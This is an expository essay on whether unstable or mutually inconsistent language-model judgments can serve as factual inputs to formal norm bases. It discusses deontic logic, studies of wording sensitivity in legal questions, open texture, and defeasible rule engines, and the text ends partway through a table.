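# Inconsistent language-model judgments as inputs to formal norms

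## How language models supply the facts that formal norms need

A norm base is a set of formally written rules stating what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted under which conditions. Lawyers and computer scientists have built such rule sets for tax, for privacy law and for groups of software agents that share an environment. A typical rule might be that if a message contains personal data, sharing it is forbidden. The condition "contains personal data" is a predicate, which is true or false of a given case. Applying the rule is trivial once a computer has the predicate's truth value, but the rule doesn't include a way to find that value, so somebody has to read the message and decide.

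Some recent systems leave that decision to a language model. The designer asks the model the question and uses its answer, the label, as the fact to which the rules apply. But the label can change when the designer rewords the question, and the labels for related predicates can contradict each other. People who work on formal norms can reasonably disagree about whether a norm base can run on such inputs and, if it can, what has to come between the model and the rules.

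### From brute facts to norms

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on multi-agent systems, in which several programs (or programs and people) act side by side. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, define a normative multi-agent system as one with explicitly represented norms that the agents can decide whether to follow. Norms on this account are soft constraints. An agent can break one, and the system then has to respond, perhaps with a sanction. So a violation, such as sharing a message illegally, does not make the norm base any less coherent.

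Obligations, prohibitions and permissions are regulative norms, which direct behaviour. But Boella and van der Torre point out in *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems* that a large part of the legal code consists of definitions that sort the everyday world into categories such as contract, money or marriage. These definitions are constitutive norms, and they follow the philosopher John Searle's formula "X counts as Y in context C". Searle called X a brute fact and Y an institutional fact. In an example from *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), the brute fact is that someone left a shop with an unpaid item, and the institutional fact is that they stole it.

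Constitutive norms let a society change what a prohibition covers without rewriting the prohibition. Boella and van der Torre consider a society that wants to keep people out of fenced fields. It could simply forbid entering a fenced field, or it could adopt a constitutive norm that a fenced field counts as property and forbid trespassing on property. Both versions produce the same violations, though the second needs more rules. If the society using the second version later wants to open riverside fields to everyone, it can add a rule that a riverside field is not property, even if fenced.

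Constitutive and regulative norms form chains. In a small rule set from Wiles's *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), someone who has signed a contract counts as an employee, and an employee may enter the office, so a fact about a signature leads to a permission. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) defines a normative system as a triple $\langle C, R, > \rangle$, where $C$ is a set of constitutive norms, $R$ a set of regulative norms, and $>$ a priority relation that resolves conflicts between norms.

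Logicians call the last step of such a chain factual detachment. The norm "if a message contains personal data, sharing it is forbidden" and the fact that this message contains personal data together imply that sharing this message is forbidden. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) also lets norms depend on what agents believe. The situation with a language model is similar, because in practice the model's label triggers the norm, whether or not the label is correct.

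### Why researchers want a language model for the grounding

Constitutive norms define terms using more concrete ones, but someone still has to decide whether the concrete terms apply, such as whether a field is fenced if its hedge has a gap. Grounding means deciding which predicates hold of a real case so that formal rules can apply to it.

Wiles calls tax software the clearest success of computational law and attributes this to its inputs, which are mostly dates, amounts and reference codes in digital form. When tax software still produces illegal outcomes, someone has usually manipulated how real events are translated into accounting categories, and the calculation is rarely at fault. Most law has much messier inputs than tax. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026), which describes a system for turning regulations into executable code, lists connecting abstract conditions to the concrete facts of a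 case as a remaining challenge.

Bad grounding can make sound rules fail, even without a language model. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm push a cube across a grid with a forbidden centre cell, while probes trained on camera images supplied the facts to a legal reasoner. The law-abiding version of the robot kept the cube out of forbidden cells in 64.7% of runs. Adding a safety margin for perception errors raised this to 88.7%. They call this problem the "grounding isomorphism gap", in which false basic statements enter an otherwise sound chain of legal reasoning.

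When the facts come as text, a language model is the obvious tool. Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024), in *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, argue that traditional normative agents rely on brittle symbolic reasoning in limited environments and often have to know the norms beforehand, which is unrealistic in open systems where norms change. They imagine a child under three asking Rosie, a childcare robot, for a large pair of scissors. Rosie has some generic norms but no list of everything that falls under them, so it queries a language model to check whether fetching the scissors would break any. Fetching them would break two, and the model suggests getting the mother's consent and bringing safety scissors instead. The approach is attractive because it can handle cases like this one, for which hardly anyone would have thought to write a rule in advance.

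There is some evidence that models can do this. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, gave five models thirty short stories about everyday norms such as queueing and not littering, with eight questions on each. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5VL, both since overtaken by newer models, matched the human answers more than 96% of the time. Norms about punishing people who fail to punish others were harder. Each question had a single wording, so these scores measure accuracy but not how stable the answers are.

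Savarimuthu and colleagues would let the model do much of the normative reasoning. A more cautious design uses the model to supply the facts and keeps the law in code. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) applies this design to a part of Dutch insolvency law that lets creditors undo certain transactions a debtor made before going bankrupt. A language model reads the case and fills in eight inputs: three yes/no values (whether there was a legal act, whether the debtor performed it, and whether it was for no consideration), two dates, and a written explanation for each yes/no value. Separate routines use earlier judgments to handle the open-textured terms, whose boundaries the statute leaves vague. A symbolic solver then applies the statute.

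The system also fixes the random seed for one model and sets a low temperature, which reduces randomness in word choice, for another. These settings make it more likely that repeating a question will produce the same answer, but they do not prevent the answer from changing when the question changes.

Researchers have also tried having language models write the rules, which introduces different errors. Wiles asked GPT-4 to translate four English legal statements into formal code, and three of the translations ran without error messages but encoded the wrong norm. The grounding problem would remain even if a careful lawyer wrote every rule by hand.

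### Unstable labels and incompatible labels

Wording instability is a change of label when someone rewords, reorders or reframes the question but the case stays the same. Models can also give different answers to exactly the same question, so only changes beyond that rate, called the repeat baseline, count as effects of wording. A change also doesn't count as instability if the new wording alters the case. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, found that adding words like "must" to everyday sentences raised GPT-4o's average rating of how strongly they expressed an obligation from 0.10 to 4.90, on a scale from 0 to 5. But "must" carries meaning, and human ratings rose too, from 1.90 to 3.33, so not all of GPT-4o's increase is a fault.

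Incompatible labels are labels for two or more predicates that cannot all be right, given how the predicates are defined. No rewording comes into it. Which combinations are impossible depends on the logical relation between the predicates:

| Relation | What it means | Impossible pairs of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Both hold of exactly the same cases | yes/no, no/yes |
| Entailment | Whenever the first holds, so does the second | yes/no |
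| Contradictories | Exactly one of them holds | yes/yes, no/no |
| Contraries | At most one of them holds | yes/yes |

Contradictories and contraries are easy to confuse. For every story, Chowdhury and colleagues asked whether a character adhered to the norm at the beginning and whether there was a violation then. In general these are contraries, because neither happens if the norm never comes into play. In their stories one or the other always happens, so the two questions behave as contradictories, and answering "no" to both is an error.

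The same care is necessary with the words of obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the standard reading, with $O$ for "it is obligatory that":

$$\text{forbidden } p := O\neg p \qquad\qquad \text{permitted } p := \neg O\neg p$$

"Forbidden" means "not permitted", so the two are contradictories. A norm base may contain no rule that settles whether an act is forbidden or permitted, but that is a gap in the rules, not a third status for the act.

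"Should do X" and "should not do X" work differently. They correspond to $Op$ and $O\neg p$. Standard deontic logic assumes that obligations never conflict, $\neg(Op \wedge O\neg p)$, so they cannot both be true. Philosophers dispute that assumption, since someone who has made two incompatible promises may feel bound by both. But both statements can be false, and for optional acts they are. For example, there is no duty to wear a blue shirt or to avoid one. On this reading the two are contraries, so a model that answers "no" to both questions may be right both times.

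In English, "it is not the case that you should" ($\neg Op$) sounds much like "you should not" ($O\neg p$), but only the first is the contradictory of "you should". Any test that counts "no" to both "you should" and its negation as a contradiction has to specify which negation it used.

### A message about a patient

A small example brings these pieces together. A hospital system has to decide whether a message may be shared, and asks a language model about three predicates:

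- $I$: the message identifies a patient.
- $P$: the message contains personal data.
- $A$: the message is anonymous.

Two constraints, or declared logical relations, connect the predicates. Any message that identifies a patient contains personal data ($I \rightarrow P$), and no message both contains personal data and is anonymous ($\neg(P \wedge A)$). Norm n1 forbids sharing a message if it contains personal data, and norm n2 permits sharing it if it is anonymous. If both norms apply, n1 takes priority over n2.

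The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 for $I$, 0.4 for $P$ and 0.7 for $A$. If the system takes the likelier answer each time, the labels are $I$ yes, $P$ no, $A$ yes. These labels violate the constraint $I \rightarrow P$, because the message supposedly identifies a patient yet contains no personal data. They satisfy the other constraint, because $P$ and $A$ are not both "yes". If the system applies the norms to the labels as they stand, n2 applies but n1 does not, so the hospital may share a message that, according to the model's own answer, identifies a patient.

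Changing the label for $P$ to "yes" would not make the labels consistent, because it would satisfy the first constraint but break the second. Together the constraints imply that $I$ and $A$ exclude each other, so at least one of those two labels must be wrong whatever the model answers about personal data. If the probabilities are read as degrees of confidence, they violate both constraints. $I \rightarrow P$ requires $P$ to be at least as probable as $I$, but 0.4 is well below 0.8. The exclusion of $P$ and $A$ requires their probabilities to add up to no more than 1, but they add up to 1.1, a violation that rounding to yes and no hides.

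### Three senses of a coherent norm base

We can call a norm base coherent if its rules do not conflict. The hospital's rules pass this test because n1 and n2 never apply together in any case that respects the constraints, and if they did, the ranking would determine which one takes priority. The hospital can check this before the first message arrives.

A stronger requirement is that the rules and the labels together do not conflict, and the example does not meet it. The label for $I$ and the constraint $I \rightarrow P$ yield $P$, but the label for $P$ yields not-$P$.

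In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, which logicians call explosion. If $P$ is true, then "$P$ or $Q$" is true for any statement $Q$. Since not-$P$ rules out $P$, $Q$ must be true. The norm base therefore implies, for example, that the hospital must send the message to a newspaper. The example still produces a contradiction if a "no" is stored as the absence of $P$ instead of as not-$P$. The first constraint then implies $P$, and the second derives not-$A$ from $P$, but the model has already answered "yes" to $A$.

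The worry is older than language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) describes how data-entry mistakes or multiple sources can leave hidden contradictions in a large store of information, so that a computer drawing inferences from it can produce spurious answers.

Finally, coherence can mean that the same case always gets the same verdict. This is a property of the system over time, and consistent labels on one occasion do not guarantee it. Suppose the model answers "yes, yes, no" for $I$, $P$ and $A$ on Monday, and "no, no, yes" for the same message on Tuesday. Both sets of labels satisfy both constraints, but sharing is forbidden on Monday and permitted on Tuesday.

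The probabilities in the example show roughly how serious this could be. If the system draws each answer at random and independently, instead of taking the likelier one, and applies the norms directly, it answers "yes" to $P$ in 40% of runs, and sharing is forbidden. In 42% of runs ($0.6 \times 0.7$), it answers "no" to $P$ and "yes" to $A$, and sharing is permitted. In the remaining 18%, neither norm applies.

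There are four main views on what to do with labels like these. The strictest is that a label that depends on the wording of the question is not a judgment about the case, and that a norm base should not accept it. The second is to rely on the rule engine, because in a formalism such as defeasible deontic logic, where a rule holds unless a stronger rule defeats it, priorities and exceptions can keep the verdicts coherent even when the labels are not. The third is to keep the contradictions but contain them. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen (2025) asks the model both to verify and to refute each basic statement, then reasons from the two answers in a four-valued logic (true, false, both, neither) in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement. The fourth is to repair the labels, changing as few as possible to satisfy the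 constraints, before applying the norms.

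## The view that judgments which depend on wording are unfit as inputs

Suppose the hospital's designer can ask the model either "Does the message contain personal data?" or "Is the message free of personal data?" For 800 out of 1,000 messages, the model answers both questions correctly. For the other 200, it answers "yes" to whichever question it gets. With the first question, those 200 messages count as containing personal data and the hospital may not share them, while with the second they count as containing none and the prohibition doesn't apply. The messages and the norms are the same either way, so the designer's choice of wording decides 200 cases, probably without the designer noticing.

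The strict view rests on this worry, which is narrower than a complaint about errors. A legislator who changes "personal data" to "health data" in a rule also changes the outcome of cases, but legislators have the authority to do that, and anyone can read the new rule. The author of a prompt has no such authority, and the two questions above are about the same fact.

On the strict view the damage is also permanent. Let $T$ be whether the message really contains personal data, $L$ the label and $V$ the verdict. If the rule engine sees the label but never the message, then

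$$I(T;V) \le I(T;L)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. However clever the engine's priorities and exceptions are, they work on the label, so they can't put back what the label lost.

That is right for a single label, but the inequality limits what the engine can extract from all its inputs together. The model's "yes" on whether the message identifies a patient is also evidence about personal data, and asking the same question in several wordings would give a system more information than asking it once. So the claim that no later step can recover the loss holds only for information missing from all the labels together.

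### Nine ways to ask about an insurance claim

The fullest defence of the strict view comes from a dispute about courts' use of language models. American judges often give a disputed word its "ordinary meaning", as everyday speakers would understand it. In 2024 the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance case. He reasoned that models trained on a huge range of everyday text could usefully predict how people use words.

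In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's judgments are fit to use as inputs only if they are robust to the framing of the question and approximate the judgments of lay readers. They also warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone with a stake in the outcome rewords the question until they get the answer they want.

Purushothama and colleagues took 138 insurance scenarios from an earlier study by Waldon and colleagues and presented each one in nine forms to fifteen models. In one scenario, Steve's policy covers car accessories while they are in or on the car, and an accident damages his GPS navigation system. The question is whether he is covered, given how ordinary speakers would understand "accessory". Fourteen of the models were open-weight, from GPT-2 up to Llama models with 70 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4. The researchers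 compared the probabilities of the possible answers at the first word of the reply instead of drawing an answer at random, so sampling noise can't explain much of what they found.

For 2,061 of the 2,070 scenario-model pairs, the nine forms produced both "covered" and "not covered" labels. The table shows how often each form's label differed from the majority of that model's nine labels for the same scenario, with percentages calculated from the counts.

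| Form of the question | Answer meaning "covered" | Labels against the model's own majority |
|---|---|---|
| Is he covered, yes or no? | yes | 9% |
| Is he covered, no or yes? | yes | 13% |
| Is he not covered? | no | 24% |
| Do you agree that he is covered? | yes | 24% |
| Do you agree that he is not covered? | no | 50% |
| Do you disagree that he is covered? | no | 61% |
| Do you disagree that he is not covered? | yes | 44% |
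| Option A: covered; B: not covered | A | 39% |
| Option A: not covered; B: covered | B | 24% |

Some of the shifts are very large. For the largest Llama model, changing the question from "do you agree that he is covered" to "do you agree that he is not covered" changed the share of "covered" labels by 44 percentage points. In the version trained to follow instructions, the share changed by 46 points.

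The headline figure of 2,061 reflects a strict standard, though, because one odd answer out of nine is enough to count a scenario as inconsistent. A better summary is the share of all labels that differed from the model's own majority, which is 32%. Fair coin flips would give about 36%, so as a group these models were only slightly more consistent than chance. GPT-4 did much better, at 18%. It gave the same answer to all nine forms on only five scenarios, but on another 120 at most two of the nine answers differed from the majority.

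The amount of inconsistency also depends on which forms are tested. Hardly anyone writing a predicate for a norm base would ask whether the model disagrees that someone is not covered, and Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge that people find this form hard too. But even without the four worst forms, only 33% of the scenarios were unanimous. Ordinary negation is also common in rules, as in "unfenced" or "not anonymous".

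Part of the trouble is that some models' answers barely depended on the scenario. On the plain yes/no question, six of the fifteen models gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 scenarios, and three gave the same answer to all 138. If a model always said "yes" and always picked option A, its answers would split five to four on every scenario. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama did that on 129 scenarios.

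Agreement with people was better, but only for the largest models and on favourable wordings. Waldon and colleagues had collected about 30 human judgments per scenario. With the plain yes/no question, GPT-4's probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people said "covered", and the largest instruction-tuned Llama's probabilities accounted for 52%. No other model passed 50% on any wording. Even with a cut-off chosen using the human answers, GPT-4 predicted the human majority on 83% of scenarios, whereas always answering "covered" would have been right on 61%.

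One of GPT-4's misses concerned a sculptor who filled her bathtub with paint, which leaked through the floor when the tub cracked. Her policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people chose that answer. A designer who used the model's confidence to identify easy cases would have accepted its answer here.

These models are old, and Purushothama and colleagues chose ones with little training beyond the basic stages because Newsom's argument rested on the amount of text models read. They report that a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues (2026) found GPT-5 relatively robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering, though its agreement with people was still lacking. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a review of research on language about language, similarly reports that the best commercial models are less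 sensitive to framing than small ones but still sometimes give implausible answers to yes/no questions.

Reasoning does not guarantee that a model's judgments will be consistent. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) tested 19 models on constitutional reasoning. Logically irrelevant features heavily influenced the answers, and the models labelled fewer than 70% of about 196,000 items correctly. The open-weight reasoning models did worse than some mid-sized models without reasoning. The strict view has less support against the best current systems than it had in the 2025 results, but the evidence does not show that newer models have fixed the problem.

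### The same question twenty times

A label can also change when the wording stays the same. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested this in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (January 2025), using 500 federal appeals on which the judges had split two to one. They used OpenAI's o1 to condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. Then they asked three models which party should win, twenty times per question, with identical text and the temperature at zero.

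Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. A question counted as unstable if even one of its twenty answers differed from the rest, and for GPT-4o and Gemini many of the unstable questions were close to that minimum. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis in them; the model had weighed the arguments differently. In one case about commercial speech, the outcome depended on whether a restriction was "no more extensive than is necessary", and the models answered that it was in some runs and that it wasn't in others.

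So the hospital's Monday and Tuesday verdicts could differ even if nobody changed the prompt. A study of rewording can overstate the effect of wording if it doesn't measure how often verdicts change when the same prompt is repeated.

Stability would not have helped much here either. The models agreed with the actual court between 46% and 54% of the time, so a perfectly stable model with that record would still be close to chance.

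### Vehicles in the park

The deeper argument for the strict view doesn't depend on any measurement. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule forbidding vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart distinguished a word's core of settled meaning from a penumbra of cases where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. He later called this feature of rules open texture. In the penumbra, studying the word or the object more closely won't give a judge the answer, so the judge has to decide, considering the rule's purpose, and should be able to defend the decision.

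A system that needs a yes or a no from the model cannot record that a case is in the penumbra, where the meaning of the word does not settle the answer. If the model answers "no" when asked whether roller skates are vehicles, the system stores that answer in the same form as "a car is a vehicle" and applies the norms to both with equal force. On this argument, even a perfectly stable label is suspect in the penumbra, because it records a decision as an observation.

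Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, develop this worry for language models. They define ambiguity collapse as a model settling on one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the ways people normally argue about meaning. Their definition covers words with several distinct meanings, such as "harmful" (physically, emotionally or to someone's reputation), and vague words with a single meaning but no sharp boundary, such as "tall". Many predicates in norms have both problems. Even after a designer decides that "harmful" means emotional harm, it can still be unclear whether a particular insult is harmful.

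One of the losses they describe applies closely to norm bases. When a model forces a borderline case into a crisp label, anyone reading the output can't tell that the case was borderline. They contrast this with researchers who sort interview material by theme and keep a temporary "miscellaneous" pile, because the passages that don't fit show where the categories need work. A norm base that receives only yes or no answers has no such pile, so its authors don't find out which of their predicates are badly defined.

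Even the insurance study has a small example. The people in it could answer "can't decide". The models had to choose.

People and institutions settle unclear terms all the time, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to pick one reading to be useful. They think models differ because one cheap system applies its readings to huge numbers of cases, users tend to treat its output as the final answer, and there is usually no identifiable author and no procedure for appeal. An Iowa school district, for instance, used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for books that depict "sex acts", which a state law had prohibited. If a librarian had made those decisions, people could at least have argued with the librarian. These problems come mostly from how institutions use models, and a hospital could fix some of them by logging each label and letting staff challenge it.

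Open texture is also a reason to doubt the argument from wording. If a case has no settled answer, a label that changes with the wording in a way reflects that better than one that stays the same. A newer model that gives the same answer under all nine wordings would satisfy the demand for robustness but make penumbral cases harder to recognize.

There are signs that models' judgments can be consistent and still biased. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 500 people and 26 models about 25 quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half the people gave the reasonable amount and the rest gave the ideal amount, while the models gave only the reasonable amount, twenty times per question. Reasonableness is an open standard, and no statute fixes the number for every case. The models' answers mostly fell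 within the human range but varied less than people's, and occasionally a model treated the standard as a fixed rule. The models' answers also favoured governments and companies more than people's did.

### Human readers disagree too

The obvious reply is that people are no better. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026), who favour using models in contract disputes, report results on a task with a checkable answer. They hid a term that the parties to a real contract had negotiated and asked readers to predict it from the rest. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the chance rate, practising lawyers 59% of the time, and the models 88%. Different models with different prompts kept giving the same answer. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote parts of the contracts, the predictions changed with the text, as one would hope of a label that depends on the case.

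Recovering a missing clause isn't the same as deciding whether a predicate applies, but a closer comparison supports the same conclusion. Martínez, in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, used words that real courts had interpreted and found that leading models predicted the linguistic consensus about as well as human judges did. Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-4 sided with the lay majority on 78% of Martínez's items, and they think judges should be wary of a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time. That caution is fair, but if judges are wrong about as often, the error rate is a weak reason to prefer them.

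These figures show that different people disagree about the same question, or that people miss the right answer. They don't measure what proponents of the strict view object to, which is the same respondent answering differently when the question changes form, as the insurance models did. A fair comparison would require putting several of the nine wordings to the same person, far enough apart that the person doesn't remember the earlier answer. Waldon and colleagues asked their participants for a plain coverage decision, so their data don't allow this comparison. People would surely be confused by "do you disagree that he is not covered", but it seems unlikely that many would change their answers when "yes or no" became "no or yes".

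Disagreement between people is also useful in a way that a wording effect isn't. Ni, Fan and colleagues point out in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* that it often reflects how subjective a task or how ambiguous an example is. If thirty readers split evenly on whether a GPS is an accessory, the policy is probably unclear.

The results on the repeated legal questions suggest that a model's instability also marks the penumbra, but only weakly. If hard questions caused the instability, different models should be unstable on the same ones. All three models were unstable on 24 of the 500 questions, compared with the 11 or 12 expected by chance, and the correlations between their stability scores were between 0.12 and 0.18. Every question came from a split court, so the set had no easy cases to contrast with the hard ones, which would tend to lower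 these correlations. Still, most of the instability seems to come from the particular model and not from the law.

There is also the practical reply that a norm base needs some source of facts, and the alternatives to a model are a person, who is slow and expensive, or a hand-written test. A keyword list gives the same label every time but would miss most of the ways a message can identify a patient. Robustness is easy to achieve if accuracy doesn't matter, so it can't be the only requirement. Purushothama and colleagues don't claim that it is, but a designer who applied only their first condition could end up with the keyword list.

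The reply that clear cases may be stable is the strongest objection to the strict view, because most of what a hospital or a tax office handles is routine. Arbel and Hoffman's models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. If labels follow the same pattern, a system could accept them on routine cases and refer the rest to people. But the designer needs a way to tell which cases are routine, and GPT-4's confidence about the bathtub full of paint shows that a model's own certainty isn't always a reliable guide.

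### What would refute the view

The strict view combines a factual claim, that labels change with the wording, with a principle, that such labels are unfit as inputs. The factual claim is easy to test on a given norm base. A tester can take real cases on which at least nine out of ten readers agree, have people confirm that several wordings of each predicate ask for the same thing, and put every wording to the model many times. If rewording changes the label no more often than repeating the same wording does, and the label matches the readers' judgment, the claim is false for those predicates and that model. The GPT-5 result is slight evidence that some current systems might pass, but a pass can't be assumed for a new set of predicates.

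If the same readers, given the same rewordings, changed their answers as often as the model did, the principle would exclude human judges too. Its defenders would then have to justify preferring human judges by their accountability instead.

Neither result would answer the argument from open texture. That would require a model that can answer "unclear" as well as "yes" or "no", and that does so mainly in cases where readers disagree. A model that answered "yes" for the car and "unclear" for the roller skates would meet Hart's objection. The evidence so far suggests that models don't do this, since their answers to reasonableness questions vary less than people's do.

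## The view that a rule engine keeps verdicts coherent

A designer can accept that a language model's labels are unreliable and still expect the norm base to produce coherent verdicts. On this view, the model only supplies the facts, and a rule engine, a program that applies formal rules mechanically, derives the verdicts from them. The same facts always produce the same verdict, and a declared priority settles any conflict between rules. Anyone who doubts a verdict can trace it back to a rule and a fact.

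Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, argue for this view using rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026 they gave Claude Opus 4.6 68 cases under an invented spacecraft certification statute, and it got seven wrong. They reran those seven ten times each, and all 70 answers were wrong. By April most of the errors had disappeared, although the model's name and version hadn't changed. A company that had tested its process in March would have been running a different one in April without knowing it.

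They propose that a language model draft the rules once, experts check the draft against test cases, and a solver make every later decision. The uncertainty is then in a written specification that people can audit. Their engine gave the expected answer in all 225 of their own scenarios, but this is weak evidence because the benchmark's formal rules define the right answers. The engine also beat each of three frontier models on an outside benchmark of 949 legal cases, which is a better test. The three researchers work for Aethis, which is deploying the engine.

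Another argument for a rule engine is that it can't produce a verdict without a rule. A compliance model can reach the correct verdict without using the rule in its prompt, and accuracy scores don't show whether it used the rule. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) describes a test that deletes the rule from the prompt, swaps it for another domain's rule or negates its obligations, and checks whether the verdict changes.

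### How defeasible deontic logic reaches a verdict

Many formal models of law use defeasible deontic logic, which combines obligations and permissions with rules that have exceptions. *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic* (Antoniou, Billington and colleagues) uses birds to explain the non-deontic part. Facts are "indisputable statements" (Tweety is an emu). A strict rule, written $\rightarrow$, has no exceptions (emus are birds). A defeasible rule, written $\Rightarrow$, holds unless something defeats it (birds typically fly). A superiority relation, written $>$, ranks rules with opposite conclusions, so "birds with broken wings don't fly" can outrank "birds fly".

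To prove a conclusion defeasibly, the engine needs a rule for it whose conditions it has already proved. It also has to check that the opposite doesn't follow from the facts and strict rules alone. Finally, every rule for the opposite must either have a condition that the engine has shown to be unprovable or be overridden by a stronger applicable rule for the original conclusion. Suppose a platypus's fur and its being a monotreme suggest that it is a mammal, while its eggs and bill suggest that it isn't. The engine concludes that it is a mammal if each reason against is overridden by some stronger reason in favour. Without priorities between the rules, it would conclude neither that the platypus is a mammal nor that it isn't.

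The deontic part adds duties that arise when someone breaches another duty. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, give this example:

$$\textit{drive car} \Rightarrow_O \neg\textit{damage} \odot \textit{compensate} \odot \textit{foreclosure}$$

A driver must not cause damage. A driver who does must compensate the victim or face foreclosure. Under the formal definition, the engine can impose the duty to compensate without proof of damage. It only has to show that it can't prove there was no damage, so a missing fact can have the same effect as a breach.

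They also prove the guarantee behind the rule-engine view. If the priorities contain no cycles and the facts never include both a statement and its negation, the engine cannot conclude that the same act is both obligatory and forbidden. The proof holds whether or not the facts given to the engine are true.

### A robot that had to repair breaches it never committed

Waldner and colleagues used a robot experiment to measure what happens when some of the facts are false. The robot arm had to push a 9 cm cube across nine cells, each about 13 cm wide, to the cell opposite the cube's starting point. The rules forbade the centre cell and required the cube to visit a yellow cell first whenever a sign was yellow. When the cube reached the yellow cell, the sign turned green if the cube had stayed out of the centre and red if it hadn't. A green sign permitted the cube to cross the centre, overriding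 the prohibition, and a red sign required the robot to stop. If the cube was in the centre while this was forbidden, a repair duty required it to leave.

The robot was not given the cube's position. A learned model used camera images to predict the result of each possible push. A probe, a small component trained to read positions from the model's internal state, then turned each prediction into a fact such as "the cube is in cell 4".

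Three agents each completed 400 runs, 50 for each of eight start and goal pairs. The "realistic" agent ignored the law when planning. The "social" agent discarded any push that it predicted would be illegal. The "deviant" agent accepted a violation if doing so gained more than about 6.7 cm of progress. The abidance figures in this table cover only the centre-cell rule.

| Agent | Reached the goal | Whole cube stayed out of the centre | Duties to leave the centre | Of which false |
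|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 99.8% | 11.3% | 203 | 58 (29%) |
| Social | 66.2% | 65.5% | 129 | 68 (53%) |
| Deviant | 95.8% | 44.8% | 141 | 57 (40%) |

The law-abiding robot, a social agent under the full set of rules, achieved 64.7% abidance. An agent that used the simulator's true positions instead of the probe achieved 93%, so false facts lowered abidance by about 28 percentage points. The error in predicting the cube's position averaged 3.1 cm, but in the worst 1% of pushes it was at least 19 cm, more than the width of a cell. Treating the cube as slightly larger than it is raised abidance to 88.7%, but this safety margin is too small to cover errors of 19 cm.

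The last two columns matter most for norm bases. The deviant agent incurred the duty to leave the centre 141 times, and on 57 of those occasions the cube wasn't there. For the social agent, more than half of these duties were for breaches that had never happened. All three agents had a similar number of false alarms, but the social agent committed fewer real breaches, so false ones made up a larger share. In the same way, most alarms in a hospital with few real breaches could come from wrong labels.

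The rules themselves worked well. In 152 runs, a new rule inserted partway through made the cube's position in the centre illegal, and in 114 of those the robot had moved it out by the next step. The system took 16.6 milliseconds to reach a verdict and logged each one with the rule and facts behind it.

But Waldner and colleagues couldn't have found the 57 false duties from the log alone, since each followed correctly from its recorded facts. They found them by comparing the log with the simulator's true positions. A hospital has no comparable record of which messages really contain personal data.

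Even with perfect perception, "in the centre cell" would have been ambiguous. If it refers to the cube's midpoint instead of its whole area, the social agent's abidance in the same runs rises from 65.5% to 94.8%.

The study shows how sound rules produce unjustified duties when their inputs are wrong. Because it used a trained probe for perception instead of a language model, its error rates don't measure how often a language model would mislabel a message.

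### The hospital's message in the engine

The hospital's two norms are easy to write in this logic:

$$n_1: P \Rightarrow \text{forbidden(share)} \qquad n_2: A \Rightarrow \text{permitted(share)} \qquad n_1 > n_2$$

With the original labels (identifies a patient, no personal data, anonymous), the engine can't prove $P$, so it discards n1, and n2 permits sharing.

Now suppose someone rewords the question about personal data and the model answers "yes". Both norms apply, n1 outranks n2, and sharing is forbidden.

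Each run is coherent by the engine's own standard. Neither set of facts contains both a statement and its negation, so the guarantee of Governatori and colleagues covers both runs, and neither produces conflicting duties. In the second run the labels $P$ and $A$ exclude each other, but only because of what the words mean, and the engine treats them as unrelated names. The priority doesn't help either, because it ranks norms, not labels, and in the first run n1 never reaches the stage where its rank would matter.

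An engine that requests only the labels it needs may not receive the contradictory ones. The predicate $I$ (the message identifies a patient) appears in neither norm, so the engine never requests its label. In the first run it receives only $\neg P$ and $A$, which are compatible. In the second it can stop after $P$, because n1 takes precedence whatever the label for anonymity. An auditor reading either log would therefore find no contradiction.

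The designer can respond by adding a constraint to the engine that anything that identifies a patient contains personal data. The verdict then depends on how the designer writes the constraint. The table covers four versions for the labels $I$ yes, $P$ no, $A$ yes.

| Constraint | How the "no" for $P$ enters | Can the engine prove $P$? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeasible, $I \Rightarrow P$ | as the fact $\neg P$ | no | permitted |
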